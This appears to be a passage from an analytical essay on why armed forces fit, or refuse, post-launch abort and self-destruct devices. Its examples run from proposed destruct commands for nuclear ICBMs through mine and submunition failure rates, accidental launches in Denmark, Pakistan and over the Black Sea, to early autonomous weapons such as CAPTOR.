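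For the Minuteman, officials looked for ways to prevent a wrongful launch rather than stop a missile already in flight. The Fletcher Committee (2016), whose papers date from August 1961, had a study on improving protection against inadvertent launch. Two years later, the United States Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on fitting permissive-link locks until a feasibility report was ready.

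The controls that the Air Force did install were weak at first. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, says that until 1977 crews unlocked their missiles with the code 00000000, which all of them knew. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code, but Blair has the better evidence. The 1973 manual required crews to keep the code switches at eight zeros under normal conditions, and their launch checklist had no step for entering another code. SAC's history for 1977 also describes removing the code from the launch centres, so the crews must have had it until then. Bellovin (2004) objects in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confuses permissive action links with other controls on use. He is right about the terms, but the code was no more secure under another name, since every crew knew it.

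According to Blair, SAC brought in real codes as a result of employing fewer crews to save money. To relieve the remaining crews, it let one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty. The two officers could then no longer watch each other, so SAC arranged for the code to arrive with the launch order. Blair thought SAC had worried far less about unauthorised launches than about safeguards that might block a wartime order, according to a passage reproduced in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*. An organisation with those priorities would also tend to refuse a destruct command.

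### How a destruct command could work

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) tried to show that a country could destroy its own missiles in flight without giving an enemy a way to destroy them too. He called a device for doing this a "destructive action link". He cited a 1979 article in which another physicist, Richard Garwin, had already discussed such systems in connection with launching missiles before an enemy attack could destroy them.

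The system must first detect the launch. Radars or sensors near the silos could do this, as could satellites that watch for the heat of rocket exhaust. Satellites or ships' radars would also detect missiles launched from submarines. A cruise missile, which flies like a small aircraft, gives off too little heat for a satellite to detect, so Frankel proposed that it carry a small transmitter to signal its launch. Because a cruise missile flies for hours, the signal could come late enough not to reveal the launch site.

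Someone then has to decide whether the launch was legitimate. Frankel reasoned that only the people entitled to order a launch can say that one was unauthorised, so the top leaders must hold both the power to launch and the power to destroy. At any level without authority to order a launch, different people should operate the launch and destruct controls. If, in a crisis, leaders delegate the power to launch, they must also delegate the power to destroy.

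Next, a control centre sends a coded signal, normally through satellites, because the curve of the Earth would block a direct transmission. Frankel calculated how powerful the satellite's transmitter would have to be. He assumed 50 separate codes of 32 binary digits (bits) each, sent six times over, which makes 9,600 bits. With pauses between messages, he allowed one minute of actual transmission out of ten, or 160 bits per second. Such a slow signal needs only a narrow band of frequencies, and a narrow band lets in little noise. The power required is

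*P* = 100 × *N* × 4π*R*² / (*G* × *A*)

where *N* is the noise in the receiver, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts, and *R* is the distance, 42,000 kilometres. *G* is how strongly a 40-centimetre dish on the satellite concentrates its signal on the Earth, 158 times. *A* is the effective area of an antenna on the warhead that receives from every direction, about 8 square centimetres. The factor of 100 makes the signal 100 times as strong as the noise, although ten times is usually enough. The result is about 12 watts, roughly what a household LED bulb uses.

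The missile must then respond, and how it could do so depends on how far it has flown, as the proposals of Frankel and of Allen and Levin show.

| Part of an ICBM's flight | Way to stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First five minutes, while the engines burn | Explosives on the missile's body, as in tests | Detection and decision may take longer than five minutes |
| Next 20 to 25 minutes, coasting through space | A satellite signal that disarms or blows up each warhead | The target country can already see the warhead on radar |
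| Last minute or so, re-entering the atmosphere | A signal that disarms the warhead | Hot gas around the warhead blocks radio until perhaps a few seconds before it explodes |

Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest method, but Frankel rejected relying on it alone because the target country would still see a warhead approaching and might fire back before it landed. The launching country would therefore have to prove that it had destroyed the weapon. He suggested sending the missile's position, time and path over a hotline so that the other side could watch the destruction.

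Even then, a sceptical government might suspect that a conventional explosion was a trick that had left the warhead intact and on course. The most convincing proof Frankel proposed was to set off the warhead itself in space, at very low power, so that satellites could detect the X-rays. But a country that had just been told of an accidental launch might mistake a nuclear explosion overhead for the start of an attack. The safeguard could be dangerous if the message arrived late or the government receiving it did not believe it.

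Cruise missiles would be easier to adapt. Their on-board computers could disarm the weapon, turn it towards an empty stretch of ocean and make it climb so that others could see it. Frankel expected this to reduce the missile's range only slightly and to require much less redesign than changing a ballistic missile's warhead. But according to Allen and Levin, nuclear cruise missiles cannot receive an abort order either. Engineering difficulty therefore cannot be the only reason for leaving out destruct commands.

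### Guessing a code and stealing one

Frankel's strongest argument is that an enemy would be very unlikely to guess the code. A 32-bit code has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the missile accepts no more than 100 attempts, the chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 43 million. An enemy who tried this against 400 missiles, each with its own code, would have about a 1 in 107,000 chance of destroying even one.

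The code would be a random number stored in the missile in advance. An enemy who intercepted one number would learn nothing about the others, whereas a collection of encrypted messages might help him break a cipher.

The codes would also have to change from time to time, and the missile field would have to send each new one to the control centre securely. Suppose the new code is 011010 and both places hold a secret key, 110110. The missile field compares the two digit by digit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, and sends the result, 010011. The control centre compares that number with the key in the same way and gets back 011010. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, as long as nobody uses the key again.

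But the figure of 1 in 43 million does not address Power's worry about knowledgeable agents, because a spy with the right code does not have to guess.

Frankel had other answers. A spy at one missile field could compromise only a small part of the force. Higher up, officials could store groups of codes at separate sites, or split each code between two centres. If a spy had a one in 100 chance of getting into each centre, and the two break-ins were independent, his chance of obtaining both halves would be one in 10,000. But the government would also need both halves, so losing either centre would prevent an abort. Storing the code in three parts, any two of which would be enough, would ease that problem. None of these measures would stop a traitor with access to every site.

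Frankel's last defence was a "disable code", a second signal that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct device. The device would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis. Once leaders had irrevocably decided to go to war, they could switch it off, even before sending the launch order, making stolen destruct codes useless. He designed this for presidents who, as the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy told him, would want to hear that there was "no risk".

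This is a good answer for a deliberate attack or a considered retaliation, but not for missiles launched on a warning of attack. Leaders would want to keep the destruct device active on those missiles in case the warning proved false, so Frankel excluded such launches from his rule for sending the disable code. The missiles would remain exposed to stolen destruct codes for as long as leaders could still change their minds. A rogue commander could also use the disable code to protect an unauthorised missile from destruction. Frankel suggested keeping the code high in the chain of command, which reduces that danger but makes the code harder to deliver in a war.

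### Added complexity and readier launches

Frankel's calculations do not cover the chance that the device itself malfunctions. Each warhead would need a receiver that worked after years in a silo or submarine and never responded by mistake. A design fault could affect the whole force, and a better code or a stronger transmitter would not fix it.

The retired submarine commanders who spoke with Frankel were "extremely uncomfortable" with destruct commands, mainly because they thought a destruct device would make missiles more complex and less reliable. They were also "implacably opposed" to the locks known as permissive action links. In 1990 the Navy still had no such locks on its thousands of nuclear weapons at sea and relied on its crews to follow procedures, although two former secretaries of defense, Harold Brown and Robert McNamara, had argued for them. If forced to choose, the commanders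 showed some preference for destruct commands over locks.

Frankel doesn't report how many retired commanders he consulted, and they may not speak for serving officers. They preferred a destruct command to locks, even though locks would have been cheaper. A lock can stop a captain from firing, whereas a destruct command acts only after he has fired. The commanders seem to have cared more about their own freedom to fire than about whether anyone could stop the missile later. A service can value control highly and still resist a safeguard that gives control to someone else.

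The destruct command might also change how leaders behave. A president who launched on warning would gain about 20 minutes, while the missiles were in flight, to find out whether the attack was real. Frankel thought this would make the threat to launch on warning more credible and so deter an attack. He mentioned that leaders might "play chicken" with missiles they expected to call off, but considered this unrealistic, given the previous 40 years.

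Some records from those years make the danger harder to dismiss. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep the Soviet Union guessing about whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". President Reagan later approved a directive that used the same option to keep Moscow "uncertain", according to the National Security Archive (2019). These officials did not propose launching missiles as a bluff, but they saw advantages in looking ready to launch, and an abort button would have made launching less frightening.

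If an abort succeeded nine times out of ten, a destruct command would do more good than harm unless it made leaders more than ten times as likely to launch by mistake. For a single stray missile, it seems worth having.

A large launch would be much harder to call off safely. If leaders fired 100 missiles on a false warning and each abort worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, at least one missile would get through in 63% of cases. The other side would also have seen 100 missiles rising and might fire back before anyone could explain the mistake. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected to the plan for launching under attack because he thought the warning systems were not good enough. A destruct command would reduce the harm from a false warning, but it would be a poor reason to trust those systems more. It is best suited to accidents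 with one or a few missiles, because leaders don't decide to launch in an accident, so having the command could not make them less careful about that decision.

### The 1971 agreement and the missing studies

In Article 2 of an agreement signed on 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union had already promised to "immediately make every effort" to render harmless or destroy any of their nuclear weapons involved in an accident. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, later described this as an international obligation to make every feasible effort to prevent nuclear war by accident.

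Frankel found it remarkable that, nearly two decades later, the United States had no way to keep this promise once a missile was in the air. Many American arms-control specialists had forgotten the provision or paid it little attention. His argument is stronger morally than legally, because the article requires effort after an accident but does not explicitly require either country to install equipment beforehand. A government with no destruct command could therefore claim that it had done all it could.

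He also looked for any official study of destroying nuclear missiles after launch, and found none. He searched the archives of the Air Force and of contractors including RAND and TRW, and spoke to programme managers at the Pentagon and elsewhere and to former senior officials. The 1961 Minuteman study is consistent with this, since its title refers to protection against an inadvertent launch rather than to stopping a missile afterwards.

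Frankel may have missed a classified study, and rejected ideas leave fewer records than weapons that were built. But if SAC had weighed the risk of sabotage against the risk of an unauthorised launch, somebody in that group would probably have remembered it. It is more likely that SAC dismissed the idea early and nobody with authority reopened the question. Frankel may have suspected something similar, because he wanted any new study to include independent experts, not only the people already responsible for nuclear safety.

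He also observed that each side would benefit if the other installed destruct commands, which helps to explain why neither had a strong reason to go first. The country that owns the missiles pays for the device and risks sabotage, while the people the missile would have hit benefit most immediately. The owner benefits too, since a mistaken launch could bring retaliation, but the armed service that buys the missile is mainly responsible for whether it works when ordered.

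Frankel's evidence about what governments had deployed and studied is American, so it does not show that Soviet or Russian designers made the same choice about automatic destruct devices. Unlike the system he proposed, a device that fired when on-board instruments detected that the missile was badly off course would need no signal, so an enemy would have no code to steal. It could stop a faulty missile, but not one that stayed on course after a mistaken launch order. Such devices on Soviet missiles in service would therefore show that a nuclear force could tolerate the added complexity, but not that it was willing to let anyone call a missile back.

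### The proposal to add a destruct command to Sentinel

John Allen and Peter Levin revived the idea in September 2024 in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Allen is a retired Marine Corps general who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Levin runs a technology company. They want the Pentagon's programme for Sentinel, the missile meant to replace the Minuteman III, to include a way to disarm warheads in flight. In 2023 the Air Force hoped to put the first Sentinels into silos during the 2030s. Adding a receiver to a missile still in development should be cheaper than rebuilding one already in service.

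Allen and Levin propose a one-way link, so the missile would receive an abort order but transmit nothing. Crews could load new codes just before launch. The order could make the rocket destroy itself while climbing, send it into outer space or disarm the warhead later in the flight. GPS satellites already transmit at about 50 bits per second, which Allen and Levin consider fast enough. At that rate, Frankel's 32-bit code would take about two-thirds of a second to send, and a 128-bit code, which would be far harder to guess, would take less than three seconds. A message that short might arrive even in the last moments of flight, after the hot gas around the warhead clears.

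They argue that officials have "grossly underestimated" how well engineers can now protect a missile's hardware and software. Methods of hiding and authenticating radio messages have improved since Power's time, but it is much less clear whether the rest of a modern weapon is equally secure. A 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office found that testers with fairly simple tools could take control of new weapon systems and go largely undetected (quoted in Borja, 2020). An attacker who got inside the missile's computer might not need the abort code.

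Allen and Levin acknowledge that their plan depends on electronics that nobody has tampered with, and they recommend stronger protection for the chip supply. The risk of tampering is closer to Power's fear of knowledgeable agents than any calculation about guessing codes is. They do not address Frankel's problem of proving to the other side that a warhead has been disarmed. If a president disarmed a missile 15 minutes into its flight, the target country's radars would still show it coming.

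## Self-destruct and abort features in mines, munitions and conventional missiles

Operational nuclear missiles have no destruct command, but many cheaper weapons carry a device that makes them harmless after a miss, a fault or a set time. International law has required some of these devices since 1907, when a peace conference at The Hague agreed on a convention to limit the danger from sea mines. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had drifted into shipping lanes and sunk merchant ships.

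The convention's text, published by the US State Department, forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss. Designers can meet these rules without using a radio signal. For example, the pull of an anchored mine's mooring cable can hold a switch closed, so that the mine disarms if the cable breaks. Neither this kind of switch nor a self-destruct timer lets anyone control the weapon after it has been deployed.

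The rules had large gaps. Governments without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible, and the convention bound countries at war only if all of them had joined it. The legal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war and does not cover modern mines that respond to a ship without touching it. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law. Even so, in September 2022 a drifting mine that should already have become harmless under the Hague rules exploded against a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea.

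### The limits for 1,000 mines

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets numerical requirements for mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. It took effect in December 1998, and the United Nations lists 106 parties.

The protocol requires anti-personnel mines that gunners scatter to be designed so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that shuts it down when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine. If 1,000 mines activate and 100 fail to self-destruct, the most allowed, the back-up must disable at least 99 of those 100.

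Those 99 mines still contain explosive and look the same as the one that works. A farmer who finds one cannot tell whether it works, and a clearance team has to treat them all as dangerous. The limits also apply only to activated mines, so they exclude any that landed without arming.

The protocol is less strict about other mines. Scattered anti-tank mines need an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation device only "to the extent feasible". Troops may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either feature if they fence, mark and guard the area. Governments could delay compliance for older stocks for up to nine years. The 10% and one-in-1,000 figures are standards for how a mine is "designed and constructed", and a government can claim to have met them based on its own tests.

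### American mines in the Gulf War

The United States used self-destructing mines on a large scale in the Gulf War of 1991. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counts 117,634 of them, nearly all dropped by aircraft. Crews could set the mines to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. According to an Army manual, each mine tests its circuits before arming, and about one in 200 fails and explodes at once. The others self-destruct when 80% to 100% of the set time has passed, so a four-hour mine may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

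The Pentagon said that only one mine in 10,000 fails to self-destruct. At that rate, about 12 of the American mines used in the war would have remained. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait reported finding 1,977. That is 1.7% of all the American mines used in the war. Many of those mines had been dropped by aircraft in Iraq, so if the count was right, the failure rate in that sector must have been higher than 1.7%.

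The Department of Defense replied that the report made "assertions and speculations" and objected to the contractor's data. The objection to the data was reasonable, because the contractor listed 746 duds of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although the services had recorded firing only 432. Either the contractor misidentified some mines or the services used more than they recorded. But the Pentagon's own figure was almost certainly too optimistic for a battlefield. The Pentagon offered no count of its own, and it had used the same contractor's data in a study of clearance costs. The Army's manual also says that 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct.

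The Pentagon may still have been honest about the tests. Over 14 years, it tested almost 67,000 of these mines at a proving ground and reported that none remained live. When nothing fails in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, in this case one in 22,000. The tests support a very low rate of live mines under test conditions, but in Kuwait the mines lay in shifting sand and extreme heat.

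The contractor also used a different measure, the number of mines that had not exploded. Some of those may have had dead batteries, which would make the two sets of figures easier to reconcile. However, members of the clearance teams told GAO that they had seen what they took to be American mines explode without being touched more than a year after the war.

A joint report on the lessons of the Gulf War found that American commanders had been afraid to use mines because of the risk to their own side. Timothy Connolly, a Gulf War veteran who later became a Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many officers had privately said they would never use scatterable mines where their own soldiers operated, even mines that were supposed to self-destruct. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines, though they could not identify the cause of many explosions. The officers'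 refusal fits the argument that armed forces reject weapons that might harm their own troops.

Poor records made the danger worse. The Air Force flew more than 35 missions with its Gator mines without reporting where they had fallen, according to an Army report, and advancing ground units ended up among the mines. A self-destruct timer is of little use to a commander who doesn't know where the mines are or when they will self-destruct. Army reports recommended mines that soldiers could turn on and off by remote control, so that friendly troops could pass. This would have added post-launch control to a weapon that previously had only a timer.

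### The M85 in Iraq and Lebanon

Submunitions, the small explosives that a shell, rocket or bomb scatters over an area, become unintended mines when they fail to explode. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reported that unexploded American submunitions had killed at least 25 American service members. GAO later counted 22. Most of the submunitions involved had no self-destruct device.

Israel developed the M85 submunition to solve this problem. One artillery shell scatters 49 of them. The shell's spin arms each one, and a fuze is supposed to detonate it on impact. If the fuze fails, a slow-burning element is supposed to detonate it shortly afterwards. According to Human Rights Watch, experts considered the M85 among the most reliable submunitions. Manufacturers and governments claimed a failure rate below 1%.

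*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compares these claims with what happened in two wars. Britain fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq in 2003, and its commanders assumed that 0.74%, or about 760, would fail. A Norwegian disposal expert who worked there usually found two to four duds from each shell, which suggests a failure rate of 4 to 8%, or 4,000 to 8,000 duds. His estimate is based on memory, not a systematic count.

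The evidence from Lebanon is much better. After the 2006 war, trained teams searched on and below the surface at several places where Israeli M85s had landed. At the three sites with enough data for a firm figure, the failure rates were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

The choice of sites is open to criticism, because clearance teams would never have listed places where every M85 exploded, but it can hardly explain the result. A 10% rate means about five duds from each shell. If the true rate were 1% and each M85 failed independently, only about one shell in 7,600 would leave five or more. King and his co-authors also left out shells that failed to open properly, including three at one site that scattered 43 duds. One of the three authors also worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns against cluster munitions. Most of the ground was hard, and the munitions were fairly new and well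 stored, so other wars may produce worse results.

The M85's self-destruct device did not prevent more duds partly because, like the main fuze, it works only if the submunition has armed. Damage from too much spin, collisions or fragments had kept many of the duds from arming, which disabled both mechanisms at once. Two mechanisms that each failed independently once in ten times would leave only one dud in 100, but if such damage affects eight in 100 submunitions, at least eight duds will remain however good the self-destruct device is. Tests conceal the problem because testers usually fire onto hard ground, where the main fuze works and the self-destruct device is rarely needed.

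| Weapon | Failure rate promised or assumed | Failure rate found |
|---|---|---|
| US scatterable mines, 1991 | 0.01% | At least 1.7%, if the contractor's count is right; 2 to 5% in the Army's manual |
| US artillery-fired anti-tank mine, study of 2000 | 0.01% | Over 7% with a short timer, over 10% with a long one |
| M85, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% | Roughly 4 to 8% |
| M85, Lebanon, 2006 | Below 1% | 9.6 to 12.2% at three sites |
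| US M77 submunition without self-destruct, 1991 | 2 to 4% for submunitions in general | 10 to 20% |

The M85 still left fewer duds than the older American submunitions that Israel also used in Lebanon. The UN-backed clearance centre there estimated that 25% of all submunitions had failed. The self-destruct device probably explains part of the difference, although the M85 was also newer and better made. An army that fits such a device can reasonably expect fewer duds, but it has no good reason to expect the failure rate it measured in tests.

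### Looser rules on mines

Governments have recently relaxed their rules on mines and submunitions, mainly because of the threat from Russia. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans all anti-personnel mines that a victim sets off, including those that self-destruct. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Ukraine, which cannot withdraw under the treaty's terms while it is at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations.

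The five countries that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II. They may therefore lay mines without self-destruct devices in fenced, guarded areas, but any anti-personnel mines they scatter from a distance must meet the 30-day and 120-day limits. Their governments had long known how mines harm civilians, but had come to see an invasion as more likely. This fits the prediction that rules loosen when a rival becomes more threatening.

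Lithuania also gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the treaty that bans cluster munitions. Norwegian People's Aid responded by re-releasing the M85 study. Its *Notice of Re-release* rejected claims that any submunition could achieve a 1% failure rate in combat, and added that even at that rate, the submunitions Israel used in Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds.

The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention. By 2002 its policy restricted two older types of anti-personnel mine that did not self-destruct to Korea. In June 2022 the Biden administration ruled out using any anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. It made an exception in November 2024, when it agreed to send Ukraine mines whose batteries run down within about two weeks. The Washington Post reported in December 2025 that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had rescinded the 2022 policy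 and ordered a new one within 90 days. The exception for Ukraine shows that a self-destruct or self-deactivation feature can help a government that wants to supply mines, because it can present them as less dangerous to civilians.

### Missiles that destroy themselves or change course

Air-defence missiles often carry a self-destruct device because a missile that misses could otherwise fall, with its warhead intact, on the people it was defending. The American Stinger, which a soldier fires from the shoulder, explodes by itself roughly 15 to 20 seconds after launch. An enemy cannot jam its timer because the timer needs no radio link.

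Some larger air-defence missiles allow some control after launch. Many home on radar waves that a ground station sends out and the target reflects, so the operators must keep the radar pointed at the target until the missile arrives. If they switch the radar off, the missile loses its guidance and can then be destroyed by a suitable on-board device. This control depends on the radar, which an enemy can jam or attack.

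Cruise missiles fly for much longer, so an operator has more time to intervene. The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, which entered service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link that lets operators redirect it in flight to one of 15 targets stored before launch or to new coordinates. The missile can also circle while they decide. At about 550 miles per hour, it takes nearly two hours to fly 1,000 miles. If a school bus parks beside the target during the flight and someone reports it in time, the Navy can send the missile elsewhere.

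Earlier Tomahawks had no such link, and the Navy used them for two decades. It added one mainly to hit targets that appear or move after launch, much as the Air Force had given the Atlas D a radio link for accuracy. The link also let the Navy call off an attack. A jammed Tactical Tomahawk can still fly to its original target, so an enemy who blocks the link stops the Navy from calling off the attack but does not save the target. The fail-safe bombers worked the opposite way, because their crews went home if they received no order to attack.

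Storm Shadow, a British and French cruise missile, can abort an attack without a link to its operators. Near the target, it compares the view from its camera with a stored image. If the two do not match and the mission planners have judged the risk to bystanders too high, the missile flies to a crash site they have chosen. Because the planners set these conditions before launch, the missile cannot respond to later news, such as a ceasefire, but an enemy cannot trigger an abort by faking a command.

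### A Harpoon in a Danish holiday village

On 6 September 1982 the Danish frigate Peder Skram accidentally launched an American Harpoon anti-ship missile. Balsved's *Missile Incident at Lumsaas* describes how it flew past merchant ships and a full car ferry, cut power lines and exploded among holiday cottages 34 kilometres away. The explosion destroyed four cottages and damaged about 130 others. A retired couple were at home a hundred metres away, but nobody was hurt.

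The crew could only wait to learn where the missile had landed. Harpoons of that time had no data link, so nobody could send a destruct command, and Balsved does not mention any self-destruct device. The missile had not yet begun to search for a target when it hit the trees.

Commander Henning Olsen, one of the navy's leading missile experts, had been testing the system after replacing some parts. He admitted that he might have overlooked warning lights. But according to the manual, nobody could launch a missile without a special key, and the key was in the captain's safe. The navy first blamed a technical fault. A week later the head of its equipment command blamed human error. Two official inquiries then held Olsen responsible, although according to Balsved the second reduced the charges to almost nothing.

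The finding against him seems an incomplete explanation. A US destroyer had accidentally fired a Harpoon during a similar test in July 1981, and the manufacturer had warned the US Navy that not following the procedures could cause a launch. The Danish navy had not heard about this. Denmark later took legal action against the manufacturer, which agreed to pay as much as the cottages' owners received in compensation.

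Immediately after the accident, the navy disconnected the cables to all its Harpoon systems. A minister later cited this precaution in parliament, but a member replied that many details of the "hovsa-missil", or "oops missile", still made people extremely uneasy, according to the parliamentary record, Folketingstidende. The navy kept the Harpoon, and in 2005 Denmark was among the first countries outside the United States to adopt an improved version, according to navalhistory.dk.

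In April 2024 Denmark closed a busy shipping lane because a Harpoon launcher on a frigate had switched on during a test and the crew could not switch it off. DW's *Denmark* quotes the military's warning that the missile might fire and fly a few kilometres. Specialists later found that the missile's booster had never been armed, according to The Maritime Executive's *Busy Shipping Lane off Denmark Closed Due to Malfunctioning Harpoon Missile*.

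### The airliner over the Black Sea

On 4 October 2001 a Russian airliner flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk exploded over the Black Sea, killing all 78 people on board. Ukrainian forces in Crimea were firing air-defence missiles at target drones that day. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in much of the former Soviet Union, concluded that an S-200 missile had hit the airliner.

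The S-200 homes on reflections of a radar beam sent from the ground, and has a device meant to destroy it if it loses its target. According to accounts of the accident, another missile had already destroyed the drone, and the S-200 flew on and homed on the airliner, some 250 kilometres from the launch site. If that is right, the self-destruct device may have worked as intended, because the missile was still receiving a strong reflection from an aircraft. A device triggered only by the loss of a target does not stop a missile from homing on the wrong aircraft.

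The operators could in principle have switched off the radar, but only if they had realised in time what the missile was following. Official findings on responsibility conflict. Ukraine paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal liability, and its courts later rejected the airline's claim that the armed forces had caused the crash.

Ukraine's defence minister lost his job, and the country stopped test launches of its larger air-defence missiles for several years. It kept the S-200 in service until about 2013. After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine brought the missile back, and in April 2024 its military intelligence service said it had shot down a Russian bomber with one.

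### The BrahMos that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile it developed with Russia, into Pakistan. The missile carried no live warhead. It crossed about 124 kilometres of Pakistani territory and came down near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. Pakistan's military said the whole flight lasted about seven minutes.

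India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August an Indian Air Force inquiry instead blamed three officers for not following standard procedures, and the government dismissed all three. The air force later told a court in Delhi that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to the launcher's junction box.

Pakistan asked whether the missile had a self-destruct device and, if so, why it had not worked. India does not appear to have answered publicly. The missile reached the ground in Pakistan, so any device either failed, did not cover this kind of error, or needed a command that nobody sent. India could reasonably want to keep the answer secret, since Pakistan could learn something from it about how to defeat the missile. But Pakistan had to decide within minutes how to interpret a missile from a nuclear-armed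 neighbour, and a demonstrable way to destroy a stray one would have made the incident less dangerous.

India reviewed its procedures and kept the BrahMos in service. India has since exported the missile to the Philippines and reportedly used it against Pakistani air bases in May 2025.

The Indian Air Force traced the launch to connectors that the crew should have detached. The Danish navy never identified such a cause for its own accident, but it disconnected its Harpoons' cables afterwards as a precaution. Disconnecting a cable is cheap, needs no code and cannot interfere with a missile after launch, so a force can accept it more easily than a destruct command. It protects against maintenance errors, but not against a deliberate launch at the wrong target.

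### Why armed forces fit these devices

The safety of a force's own people explains the pattern best. The United States uses nearly the same gun, the Phalanx, at sea and on land. On ships it fires solid metal rounds, which fall into the water if they miss. When the Army used a version to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars, it chose explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air, because misses would otherwise have landed on the base or the surrounding town.

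The M77 submunition also fits this explanation. The Army bought it without a self-destruct device. Army officials told GAO that they had expected to use it against a Soviet attack in Europe, where American troops would be defending and would not have to cross the ground it had covered. In 1991 American troops did advance over ground that submunitions had covered, and Army reports then recommended adding self-destruct devices, although the danger to civilians had existed from the start.

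Law seems to have had less influence on the original decision to fit self-destruct features. According to the Pentagon, all American self-destructing mines have used the same basic design since 1970, 26 years before Amended Protocol II. The protocol probably matters more for countries that would otherwise buy cheaper mines. Even the Hague convention relied on "perfected mines" that some navies already owned.

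Cost discourages forces from fitting these devices, especially to weapons they use by the thousand. After two batches of American submunitions showed failure rates above 40% in 1990, a testing document suggested making up for duds by firing more shells. That restores the effect on the enemy but leaves more duds. It is much easier to fit an expensive data link to a missile that costs a million dollars or more than to a submunition the size of a torch battery.

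Secrecy is a plausible motive for fitting self-destruct devices to some weapons, since they can keep an enemy from recovering a missile or mine intact and learning how it works. In November 1939 the British recovered an intact German magnetic mine from the mud off Shoeburyness and quickly developed ways to protect ships against that type. But secrecy cannot explain the devices in ordinary submunitions, whose design most armies already know.

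Fear of enemy interference better explains which self-destruct or abort device a weapon has than why it has one at all. Mines, submunitions and small air-defence missiles use timers and sensors that receive no outside signals. The Tactical Tomahawk accepts signals, but the Navy could tolerate the risk because an enemy who interfered with one conventional missile would not disarm the country. The Navy's willingness to put an abort link on a Tomahawk is therefore weak evidence of whether one would be acceptable on a nuclear missile such as the Minuteman.

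## Weapons that search for their own targets: what was fielded, restricted and cancelled

In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine that could identify a submarine by its sound and launch a torpedo at it without further orders. Over the next forty years the United States and Israel developed several more weapons that searched for their own targets. Armed forces bought some, restricted others and dropped at least one that had passed its tests. A weapon that passes its tests but never enters service is strong evidence that armed forces refuse weapons they cannot control, provided they rejected it for fear of losing control.

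| Weapon | What it searched for | Area and time | Could anyone stop it? | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR mine (US) | Submarines | Water within range of its sonar; months | No | Fielded in 1979, since retired |
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (US) | Ships | Hundreds of square nautical miles; minutes | No | Fielded in the early 1980s, withdrawn in the 1990s |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon (US) | Armoured vehicles | About 17 acres; seconds | No | Fielded; used in Iraq in 2003 |
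| LOCAAS (US) | Missile launchers and other vehicles | 44 to 62 square miles; up to 30 minutes | Only in later test versions | Tested, then cancelled |
| Harpy (Israel) | Radars that are transmitting | A large area; a few hours | No | Fielded and exported |
| Harop (Israel) | Radars, or whatever its operator picks on camera | A large area; several hours | Yes, while its link works | Fielded, exported and used in combat |
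| Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode (US) | Aircraft and missiles | The surrounding airspace; as long as the mode is on | Yes, if the crew acts within seconds | Still in service, with changes after accidents |

### CAPTOR, the Tomahawk and the Sensor Fuzed Weapon

CAPTOR waited far longer than the other weapons, but where there was little besides submarines to hit. Work argues convincingly that it was safe for surface ships and friendly submarines, but his reasons are less convincing for neutral navies. India and Libya, for instance, operated Soviet-built submarines, which might have sounded much like Soviet ones, and nobody would have given their captains the charts. The Navy intended CAPTOR for a war with the Soviet Union, when neutral captains would have had good reason to stay away, but the Navy never had to test that assumption.

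The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) would have searched among many more bystanders. It was the missile in the earlier example, in which a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of 700 square nautical miles after the missile's half-hour flight. The ship's reported position was also out of date before launch. If a patrol aircraft had sighted the ship an hour before launch, the circle grew to about 6,400 square nautical miles, and the missile's radar might have found any tanker or ferry inside it.

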